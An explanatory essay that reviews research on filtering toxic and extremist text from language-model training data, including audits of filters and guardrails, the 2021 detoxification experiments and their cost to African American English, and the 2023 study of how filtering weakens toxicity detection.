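Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the 76.8% figure doesn't mean that the word list would remove that share of all web sentences about transgender people. Suppose the list flags 50 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag another 50 about the first group but only 15 about the second. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rate would be 50% for the first group (50 of 100) and 77% for the second (50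 of 65), even though it flagged the same share of all sentences about each.

It is not even clear which sentences the rates cover. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%.

The guardrails' gaps could partly result from the same selection. If most of the flagged sentences about a group contain sexual words, any system that reacts to sexual content will flag that group more. The gap between women and men is more credible for the word list, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found it among all sentences that name people. Selection can also hide a gap. Dolma's classifier removed Western women three times as often as Western men in their benchmark, but it seems to treat women and men almost alike in the 2026 audit.

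Stranisci and colleagues also measured how far the systems agree, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two systems agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. If each system flags 10% of sentences at random, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly sentences that neither flags. If they instead agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

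Qwen3Guard, a modern guardrail with eight billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.60 with MD-Judge but only 0.30 with Llama Guard, another modern guardrail. It agreed more with C4's word list, a list of rude words made for autocomplete, at 0.50. This doesn't prove that Qwen3Guard merely spots words, since an excellent pornography detector would also agree with a list of mostly sexual terms. All three guardrails agreed only weakly with the slur list and the two toxicity classifiers, which are more closely related to hate.

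The filters also let through text that a guardrail flagged. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge classified 2,948 (about 1.1%) as "representation and toxicity", the category closest to hate speech. It is unknown how many of these are hateful, and the number that are extremist may be smaller still. Llama Guard flagged sentences that the filters had not, mostly for privacy and intellectual property, which none of the filters was built to detect.

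### Why almost every Central American sentence was flagged

The audit's most striking results are for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations scheme the researchers used. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the Central American sentences, compared with 26.2% for other regions, and the word list flagged 99.3%. Ordinary writing about Guatemala or Mexico is unlikely to contain an obscene word in 99 of every 100 sentences, even when the sentences were chosen because a filter had flagged them.

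Near-duplicate pages are a plausible explanation. A dating or pornography site might publish the same advertisement hundreds of times with small changes, and each copy would count as another sentence about Central Americans. There must have been at least 400 such sentences, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them and one flagged sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to a higher percentage, but 400 sentences could still come from a handful of templates.

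Stranisci and colleagues don't report removing duplicates or say how many websites these sentences came from, so their paper can't settle the question. Their margins of error treat each sentence as independent, so 400 copies of one advertisement would count as 400 separate pieces of evidence. Counting the distinct sentences and sites in the data would be a simple check. Duplicates also matter in practice because developers usually remove them before training, which might eliminate most of these sentences whatever the filter did.

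### Two annotators and 500 sentences

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences to see whether people would agree with the systems. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about nine in ten removals are mistakes.

The sample makes the figure look worse than it would be on ordinary web text. The researchers chose more sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be the borderline ones. As an invented example, suppose annotators would keep 95% of disputed sentences and 40% of those that every system flags. They would keep 89.5% of a sample with nine disputed sentences for every undisputed one, but only 67.5% of a sample with equal numbers of each.

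The two students also disagreed on 15% of the sentences (a kappa of 0.46). That is more than the share of flagged sentences they supposedly wanted to remove, so the result depends heavily on how split votes are counted. Their judgments are enough to show that the systems make many mistakes, such as flagging a description of a lesbian character and a drag queen in a film, but two people are too few to establish a general error rate.

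A "keep" label also doesn't mean that a text is harmless. One sentence accuses the Democrats of using asylum as a pretext to "allow massive numbers of foreigners into the country" for votes. The annotations list it among the political viewpoints worth keeping. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did. The claim resembles the "great replacement" conspiracy theory, which white nationalists promote, though it doesn't mention race. The sentence is one of the few examples in the audit that concern extremism rather than toxicity or sex.

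### What a better filter would have to show

A filter needs to catch abuse as well as avoid removing minority voices. HateBERT flagged almost nobody in the audit, but a filter that flags so little also protects almost nobody. Sabadin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure wrongful flags and missed abuse together, because both happen when filters judge words instead of what a message does. For example, making a filter less sensitive to avoid flagging AAE speakers would also let through more of the abuse aimed at them.

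HateCheck, a test suite published in 2021, includes sentences that share a word but differ in purpose, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". None of the four detectors tested on it correctly classified more than about 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, although all four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Swearing for emphasis is more common in training data than friendly uses of a slur.

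Newer systems do better on such tests, but unevenly. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in 11 languages, ranging from a keyword list to two recent multilingual guardrails. They measured how reliably each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless lookalikes, and compared this with the accuracy of a single native speaker. The systems fell short of the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

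Developers can also train a classifier to rely less on dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to penalize a toxicity classifier for relying on signs of African American English (AAE). The classifier then flagged substantially fewer harmless AAE texts and detected hate speech almost as well as before.

Arnett and colleagues changed the labels instead, applying their rule to disregard slurs and using separate scores for race, gender, religion, disability and violence. In principle, a reclaimed slur would no longer count against a text. But the language model Llama 3.1 produced the two million labels, and the researchers checked its labeling against human ratings of only 15 passages. Any bias in the model against a dialect could pass into the filter.

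The most useful evidence about a filter in use would be its error rates by dialect and the share of hateful text it catches, both at the threshold its developers chose. Such figures are rare. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found one notable exception, *Dolma*. *Dolma* tested its toxicity classifier on Reddit posts in several national varieties of English, but not on AAE.

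## The 2021 detoxification experiments and their cost to minority dialects

Audits of C4 and later corpora count the text that filters remove, but the auditors didn't train models to measure the effect of removing it. In 2021, two research teams "detoxified" language models, making them less likely to write toxic text, and measured what else changed. Both found that the models became worse at predicting African American English (AAE), and that their predictions of White-aligned English worsened less. Both teams studied toxicity, and neither tested extremist writing separately.

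### Why researchers wanted to detoxify models

Both teams built on RealToxicityPrompts, the 2020 test in which harmless half-sentences often led models to write abuse. Gehman and colleagues suspected the training data was the cause, so they ran the Perspective API over GPT-2's corpus and found that 4.3% of its documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 documents in the corpus in communities that Reddit has banned or restricted. Many pages shared there were news articles, so a page isn't necessarily extremist because it was shared in one of these communities.

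The researchers' main measure of a model's output is expected maximum toxicity. For each prompt, they take the highest toxicity score among the model's 25 continuations, then average these scores across all prompts. For example, if three continuations of one prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and three of another score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the maximums are 0.9 and 0.3, and the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6. The average of all six scores is only about 0.32, so the measure describes a model's worst output rather than its typical output.

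Their other measure, the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation, is also strict. If each of a prompt's 25 continuations had a 3% chance of being toxic, 53% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation.

Gehman and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. Training it further on non-toxic documents lowered its expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.51 to 0.37. Blocking every word on the Shutterstock list from its output lowered the figure only to 0.48. They asked whether a model could fully forget toxic text. One way to avoid that problem is to remove the text before pretraining, but they warned that filtering with Perspective could remove writing by African Americans.

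### Filtering C4 at three thresholds

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this at DeepMind. They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and others on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds are very low. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more. For each of those, the 0.2 filter removed about 25 documents and the 0.05 filter removed about 130. All three filters would remove the white-nationalist post that scored 0.61.

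The team compared filtering the training data with two methods that leave it unchanged. Steering uses a small classifier of the model's internal activations to adjust them towards less toxic text as the model writes. An output filter has the model generate up to four continuations and returns the first that a separate toxicity classifier accepts, or the least toxic if it accepts none. The table shows how often each model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25.

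| Model | C4 documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Standard with steering | 100% | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| Standard with output filter | 100% | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Filter at 0.05, steering and output filter | 22% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

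The output filter alone worked better than removing 78% of the training documents, even though the training filter had an advantage because Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the results. This result favors keeping the text and controlling the output, at least for a developer who runs the model on its own servers.

### Automatic scores and human raters

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate about 300 continuations from each model. The human toxicity ratings fell too, so the models really had become less toxic. But when Perspective scored a strongly detoxified model's continuation above 0.75, raters usually found it harmless. One such continuation, a description of a Belgian-style ale, scored 0.90.

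This can happen even if Perspective makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose it flags 100 of a model's outputs, 90 correctly and 10 wrongly. If detoxification removes 85 of the toxic outputs and leaves the harmless ones, 10 of the remaining 15 flags are wrong. Any further effort to reduce the score would mostly suppress harmless text.

Many of the outputs wrongly flagged as toxic involved minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged outputs and 30.2% of those from the model filtered at 0.05. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear. The human ratings also have problems, because the instructions didn't specify whether quoting toxic text to disagree with it counts as toxic, or whether being rude about Nazis does.

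Later work casts doubt on comparing toxicity scores between papers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored published outputs with a newer version of Perspective. One detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% for the same text. Welbl and colleagues report a 17-fold improvement over the best earlier result on non-toxic prompts, but they took that result from the 2020 paper, so changes in Perspective could explain some of the improvement. Comparisons among their own models are less likely to be affected. Once Perspective closes, nobody can rescore these outputs with it, though Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million other texts.

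### What the filtered models predicted worse

Welbl and colleagues mainly used loss to measure the negative effects of filtering. They calculated it by averaging −ln *p* over the tokens in a test document, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

The 0.05 filter raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.47 (perplexity from about 10 to 12) on documents that scored below 0.1 for toxicity. On documents that scored 0.5 or more, it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.52 (perplexity from about 14 to 34). Even the 0.2 filter, which kept most of the corpus, raised the loss on those documents to 3.16.

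Across C4 as a whole, the model trained on text filtered at 0.05 did about as badly as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. But the small model predicted toxic text much better (a loss of 2.91) and the least toxic text slightly worse (2.55). Filtering therefore reduced the larger model's knowledge of toxic writing in particular. Its F1 score for detecting toxicity fell only modestly, from 0.78 to 0.73 (1 is perfect). A larger experiment in 2023 tested that effect more directly.

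Filtering also made the models worse at predicting even harmless text about some groups. In Wikipedia sentences about actors, the standard model did equally well on women and men, but filtering raised the loss more for women. In sentences about Americans of different ethnicities, the loss rose more for minorities than for European Americans. It rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best.

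To test the effect on dialect, the team used tweets, sorted by the same tweet-based model that other researchers applied to C4. This model should be more reliable on tweets than on web pages. Before any toxicity filtering, loss was already higher on AAE tweets (5.53) than on White-aligned ones (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, versus 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. The average score in both groups was above 0.2, so even the mildest filter would probably remove a lot of casual writing, whoever wrote it.

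These results may overstate the harm from a more ordinary filter. Welbl and colleagues note that content moderators would use thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9, and that Jigsaw's work to reduce bias concentrates on higher scores. They also did not train a comparison model on a random 22% of C4. Any large cut in training data, even a random one, might hurt a model's performance on a rare dialect more than on a common one.

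A filter can also do serious harm while barely raising the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most −(ln ε)/*n*, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. If a filter rejected 9,999 of every 10,000 texts about actresses, the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most 9.21/100, or about 0.09, although the system would almost never write about actresses. The output filter in the table raised the loss by no more than 0.13 for any group, but that doesn't show it treated the groups fairly.

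### Four methods on a finished model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, did not filter pretraining data. They started with GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained, and tried four ways of detoxifying it:

- training it further on non-toxic comments
- the same kind of steering that Welbl and colleagues used
- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on toxicity data
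- an output filter that generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic

All four methods learned from Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

The researchers tested the models on non-toxic tweets in African American English (AAE) and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. Because the paired tweets have the same meaning, differences in topic can't explain a gap between the dialects. Each method that changes the model's predictions raised perplexity more on AAE than on White-aligned English. Perplexity also rose more on tweets that mention minorities. Steering multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim" and by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets.

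GeDi produced the most extreme result. GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest tested setting. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives almost no chance to a few words that a person actually used, even if the text it generates is readable, so the ratio does not mean that its replies were hundreds of times worse.

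The researchers therefore also had crowdworkers compare continuations from detoxified models with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts for topic, fluency and style, and all of them tended to change the subject. One tweet described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the White-aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample is small, and crowdworkers often misjudge AAE, as Xu and colleagues point out, so the style and fluency ratings are less certain than the change of subject.

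### Did biased labels cause the gap?

Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in a set of examples but mislead a model elsewhere. Some arise because annotators mistake African American English (AAE) for rudeness. Others arise because abusers often target minorities, so a word like "Muslim" appears in many toxic comments. A classifier trained on these comments can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, and a detoxified model then avoids it.

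This explanation fits the finding that stronger detoxification widened the gap, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets, and AAE tweets may differ more from those comments than White-aligned tweets do. Xu and colleagues accept that this mismatch explains part of the general loss of quality. They could have tested their explanation by repeating the experiment with corrected labels, or by training GPT-2 further on randomly chosen comments.

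Later summaries don't clearly distinguish the two experiments. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites both as showing that detoxifying training data marginalizes minority groups, but only Welbl and colleagues filtered a pretraining corpus. The evidence against filtering pretraining data for toxicity therefore comes mainly from one set of models, all trained on C4.

### How the loss could reach a user

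Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord's chatbot, "My heat be going out at night." In African American English (AAE), this use of "be" means the heat goes out repeatedly. A model that predicts AAE poorly might treat the problem as a single outage and tell the tenant to wait until morning, while a model steered away from AAE might change the subject. The tenant could rewrite the message in mainstream English, but Xu and colleagues consider having to do so a harm in itself, and one that may discourage AAE speakers from using such systems at all.

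Neither 2021 experiment tested conversations like this, and models have since improved. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested three model setups on 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, identified five grammatical features, including this "be", with an F1 score of 0.91 when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning it scored 0.69, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. At least one recent model can therefore identify the grammar when asked, though it may still misread it in a request.

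Recent models still write little AAE. All three setups used less of it than the human speakers when they continued the conversations, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency. This may not be a fault, since AAE speakers in a 2025 study cited by De Timmerman and colleagues rated chatbots lower the more AAE the chatbots used.

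Training a larger model doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher models, reports that larger models predicted both dialects better but that the gap between them stayed about the same. None of these later studies compares filtered and unfiltered versions of a model, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from filtering.

### Filtering by what a document makes likely

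In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) at Cohere, an AI company, tried to build a finer filter. They wrote "trigger phrases" that summed up views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." They placed each phrase after the opening of a document and used a language model to calculate how likely it was to follow. If the probability was high, they assumed the document expressed similar views and removed it. This comes closer to filtering for extremism than a toxicity score does. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, missed most of what the method removed.

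The team applied the method after a blocklist, and the two together removed 3.7% of the corpus. Models trained on the remaining text were less toxic than models trained with the blocklist alone, and did better on two language benchmarks. But eleven of the company's staff judged only 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful. Another 5.86% explained a sensitive topic or argued against hateful views, and 83.16% were harmless. Harmful documents were about 14 times as common among the proposed removals as in the remaining text, but explanations and counter-speech were also about seven times as common. The researchers did not test the method's effect on AAE.

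A developer who uses this filter to keep white-supremacist writing out of one model also needs another model that has already learned to predict such writing. Ngo and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion parameters, trained before they applied either filter. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find documents related to the phrases.

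## The 2023 filtering experiment: less toxic output, weaker detection

The 2021 experiments mainly measured how well detoxified models predict text. Welbl and colleagues also tested detection and found a modest loss at a very strict threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured both detection and toxic output, at thresholds closer to those a developer might use. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the training text. Stricter toxicity filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at detecting it. The tests cover offensive and hateful text, but not extremist propaganda.

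### Training and testing the models

The team used two corpora, C4 and the Pile. They rebuilt C4 without its word-list filter so that they could test that filter separately. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, web pages, court opinions and computer code. The team scored each document's toxicity with Perspective and made five filtered versions of each corpus, removing documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. For C4 they also built an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents (those below 0.06).

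To measure toxic output, the team prompted each base model with the half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and with prompts that mention a gender, race or religion. They counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it 0.5 or higher.

To measure detection, they first fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. They did this separately for three datasets and tested the model on held-out examples from each:

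- Social Bias Frames, a set of posts labelled for offensiveness
- ToxiGen, the GPT-3 statements about minorities
- DynaHate, a set of hateful and harmless statements that people wrote over several rounds to fool a classifier (the team tested on rounds three and four)

Detection is measured by AUC, the percent chance that a model scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50, and perfect ranking gives 100. To summarize the four tests, the team averaged the percentage changes in AUC from the unfiltered model. They did the same for the measures of toxic output. The table shows the results for C4.

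| Filter | Data kept | AUC, DynaHate round 4 | Detection, average change | Toxic output, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, below 0.06 | 92.2% | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 83.4 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |
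| Word list | 78.6% | 81.8 | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Even the strictest filter left the models able to write toxic text. With no filter, 41.8% of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25. With the 0.3 filter, which removed 39% of the corpus, 19.8% did.

A developer who copies a threshold from a paper can't assume that it will remove a similar amount of text. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, while a filter at 0.5 removed 24% of the data in the 2023 experiment. Part of the reason is that the experiment's version of C4 still included pages containing words on the word list, and those pages tend to be long. The two teams may also have used different versions of Perspective or submitted documents differently.

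### The loss was largest on statements written to fool a classifier

At a threshold of 0.3, the AUC fell by about 2% on Social Bias Frames and 1% on ToxiGen, but by 8% and 10% on the two rounds of DynaHate, so DynaHate accounts for about 86% of the average loss. Given 100 pairs of one harmless and one hateful statement from DynaHate's round four, the unfiltered model would rate the harmless statement as more likely to be hateful in about 16 pairs, and the filtered model in about 24.

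One possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to detect the common forms of abuse, whatever its pretraining data contained. Statements written to fool a classifier, like those in DynaHate, avoid the common forms, and a model may need broader pretraining data to understand them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Because people who post propaganda also try to get past moderators, a model's DynaHate score may predict its usefulness to a moderator better than its average score does.

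The small drop in detection scores on ToxiGen may understate the harm from filtering, because most of the dataset's labels depend on the prompt given to GPT-3 and not on what it wrote. A model fine-tuned on ToxiGen may therefore score well partly by recognizing the style GPT-3 produces for each kind of prompt.

Percentage changes in AUC also make the loss in detection look smaller than it is. The unfiltered model's average AUC was 88.9, so it misranked about 11.1% of pairs. The model filtered at 0.5 misranked 12.7%, and the one filtered at 0.3 misranked 15.7%. The 0.3 filter therefore cut toxic output by 52% but increased detection errors by about 41%, a much less attractive trade than a 5% drop in AUC makes it look.

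### How much of this could be chance?

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per filter because each was expensive, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs. Their tables give some indication, since they list two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, one in the toxicity results and one in the quality-filter results. These differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on round three of DynaHate. The 0.5 filter lowered the four AUCs by between 0.6 and 2.3 points, so any one of those drops could be noise.

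The order of the results is harder to dismiss, because average detection declined with every stricter threshold on both C4 and the Pile. If the filters had no effect, the chance of five scores falling in exactly that order would be 1 in 120.

The size of the loss at the strictest threshold is less certain. On the Pile, the 0.3 filter removed 40% of the data, almost the same share as on C4, but the AUC on round four of DynaHate fell by 2.8 points, compared with 8.6 on C4. Average detection fell by 2.7%, about half as much as on C4. Toxic output also fell less, by 31%. Either toxic web pages matter more in a corpus made only of web pages, or the C4 result came from an unlucky training run.

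The results for toxic output have a different weakness, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the text and to score the models, as Welbl and colleagues did. Perspective also changed over time, and Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring with a later version changed the ranking of 37 models on another toxicity benchmark. Longpre and colleagues did most of their scoring within a short period, which should limit the effect of such changes. The detection results are less circular because people labelled the Social Bias Frames and DynaHate datasets.

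Perspective misses some extremist text, which also limits what the experiment can show about extremism. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which the tool detected antisemitism only at a basic level. They add that it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, which is perhaps a fifth of an average C4 page. Unless the experimenters split pages into pieces, a page that became hateful further down could have passed the filter. The filtered models were therefore probably still trained on much politely worded extremist text, and their scores can't show the effect of removing it.

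### The word list compared with the classifier

On C4, the word list and the 0.5 threshold both reduced detection by 1.8%, but the list cut toxic output by only 25.6%, compared with 35% for the threshold. The list's results were closest to those of the 0.7 threshold, which removed 14% of the data, compared with 21% for the list. A developer using C4 could therefore have kept more text, with about the same amount of toxic output, by using the classifier at 0.7 instead of the list.

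On the Pile, the classifier's advantage disappears. The list and the 0.5 threshold each reduced detection by 1.6%, and the list cut toxic output slightly more (28.0% against 26.7%). However, the list removed 29% of the corpus, compared with 19% for the classifier. Perspective's double role also favors the classifier here. Together, the results from the two corpora don't show that either method gives a better trade-off between detection and toxic output, although the classifier discards less text.

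These figures do not account for harm to minorities. The experiment did not measure either filter's effect on African American English or on text about gay people, both of which the word list harmed especially badly.

### Less data or less toxic text?

Filtering also shrinks the corpus, so the models might have become worse at detection simply because they had less to learn from. The cleanest test would be to remove a random 39% of C4 and compare the result with the 0.3 filter. Longpre and colleagues didn't run that comparison, but other models in their study help separate the two explanations. They trained models on versions of the Pile that were each missing one kind of source, and this table shows the results alongside those for the 0.5 toxicity filter.

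| Removed from the Pile | Share of data removed | Detection, average change | Toxic output, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents above 0.5 | 19% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| Academic papers | 13% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Books | 7% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 27% | −1.9% | −2.1% |

Removing all the code and mathematics cut as much data as the toxicity filter did but didn't reduce detection. Removing the books cut about a third as much data and reduced detection by 1.3%, so the kind of text matters more than the amount. Books and web pages contain the most toxic text in the Pile, which fits the idea that a model learns to detect toxic text from examples. But they are also the most varied sources. Removing Common Crawl reduced detection more than the toxicity filter did while barely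 changing toxic output, so variety probably helps too.

The quality filters are further evidence against the "less data" explanation. These used the classifier with which Google had filtered web pages for its GLaM and PaLM models, keeping text that resembled Wikipedia and books. The strictest version removed 54% of C4, yet average detection rose by 1.8%. (The caption above these results says that quality filtering weakens detection, but the figures show an improvement at every threshold except the mildest, where the change was −0.1%.)

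Toxic output also rose, by 7% to 11%. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in their corpora scored better for quality than documents with little toxicity. Novels, for instance, contain well-edited sentences along with swearing and sex. A quality filter can therefore keep toxic text while removing junk. This can't be the whole explanation, because a filter that removed the *highest*-quality text also raised toxic output, by 9.7%. Chance may have contributed, since the strictest quality filter raised toxic output by about 4% instead of 9.6% when measured against the other set of scores for unfiltered C4.

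Having less data is a more plausible explanation for the loss of general ability. Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.0% at the 0.5 threshold and 2.7% at 0.3, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller corpus may be the reason. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran the control that the 2023 experiment lacked, on a much smaller scale, with a model trained on about 100 million words. Removing every toxic sentence slightly lowered the model's scores for grammar and basic knowledge of the world. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered them equally, so those losses came from having less text. The model's preference for stereotypes fell much more when the toxic sentences were removed, so that change depended on their content. The study didn't measure toxicity detection.

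A corpus of 100 million words can't lose much text without harm, so the result may not apply to C4, which is far larger. Every model in the 2023 experiment trained for 88,064 steps, each on 4,096 passages of up to 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens in total. Because the amount of training was fixed, filtering made the model repeat some of the remaining text. Dodge and colleagues count about 198 billion tokens in C4 without the word-list filter, so the model trained on unfiltered text went through most of it once, while the model trained on text filtered at 0.3 went through its smaller corpus about one and a half times. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* cites research in which training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text.

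The filter may instead have harmed question answering by removing good prose. Highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, and a whole-document filter removes an entire long article or story based on its overall score. *Dolma* reports the opposite effect on general ability. A 1.2-billion-parameter model performed better when its training data passed through content filters, including one for toxicity, than with no filtering. *Dolma*'s classifiers scored text sentence by sentence, which may partly explain the difference, though the two studies also used different corpora and benchmarks.

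### The advice to filter in reverse

In the toxicity experiment, the inverse filter gave the best detection scores on all four tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers to use an inverse filter when they want a model for detecting toxicity. The extra toxic output matters little for such a model, because a moderation classifier returns a score rather than text for the public. They also suggest that developers in general should prioritize detection during pretraining, since they can reduce toxic output later with post-training or steering.

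The evidence for the inverse filter is thin. It comes from one model on one corpus, and the filter hardly changed the mix of text. Documents scoring above 0.5 rose from 24.2% to 26.2% of the data. The model's average score for question answering also rose by 1.7%, so the filter may have removed text that was of little use for anything. The largest gain was on Social Bias Frames, from 91.2 to 93.2, but the other score for unfiltered C4 on that test was 93.1.

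The strictest quality filter also matched or beat the inverse filter on three of the four tests and trailed it by only 0.1 points on the fourth. A developer building a detector could get the same benefit by removing badly written pages, without discarding harmless text on purpose. The results better support the weaker recommendation to avoid strict toxicity filters when building a detector.

### From a fine-tuned detector to an assistant

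Before each detection test, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 labelled examples, or 1.28 million examples counting repeats. The filtered models still scored lower after this training. A moderator who pastes the hiking invitation into a chatbot doesn't fine-tune it first. A chatbot that has had no similar training must rely more on its pretraining, so filtering could hurt it more. But modern post-training may include plenty of moderation examples, which could make up for some of the loss. Longpre and colleagues suspect that their findings also apply to models that people simply prompt, but they didn't test this.

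The figures for toxic output come from base models, which had not been trained to refuse. If post-training removes most toxic output anyway, a filter that halves it in the base model adds little, and the model may still be worse at detecting toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested part of this argument by adding posts from the forum 4chan to C4.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the detection test on larger models. Filtering might weaken detection less in a larger model, because the model may learn enough from the few hateful pages that the filter misses. It might also weaken detection more, because a larger model may have learned more from the pages that the filter removes. In the same 2023 study, the age of the pretraining text affected the 1.5-billion-parameter models more than the 20-million-parameter models, so the effects of data choices don't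 always shrink as models grow. Exact repetition will be impossible once Jigsaw closes Perspective.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining produced models that lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. Filtering out toxic text has not given such lasting protection. *Deep Ignorance* speculates that this is because toxicity, unlike making a weapon, requires no precise knowledge. If that is right, filtering out extremist forums might leave a larger model quite capable of abuse but without the knowledge of codes such as 88 that a moderator needs.

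## Adding 4chan posts to the training data

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize detection during pretraining and reduce toxic output afterward. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by four researchers at Harvard, goes further and proposes that training on toxic text makes a model's toxic output easier to reduce later. The researchers trained small models on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. Models trained on some 4chan text were more toxic at first, but after every treatment the team tried for reducing toxicity, a model trained with 10% 4chan text was less toxic than one trained on C4 alone.

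The posts came from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where users often express white-supremacist and antisemitic views. These posts are therefore closer to extremist text than anything in the earlier filtering experiments, but the researchers scored the models' output with Perspective, so the results still concern toxicity.

### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that activations lie further along it when the concept is present. A model learns far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts must share directions, which researchers call superposition.

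The Harvard team hypothesizes that when a concept is rare in the training data, the model represents it with a direction that overlaps heavily with those of unrelated concepts. If the direction for toxicity overlapped with the one for medical vocabulary, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity would also make it worse at medicine. Training on more toxic text might make the direction for toxicity more distinct, so developers could suppress toxicity with less damage to the model's other abilities.

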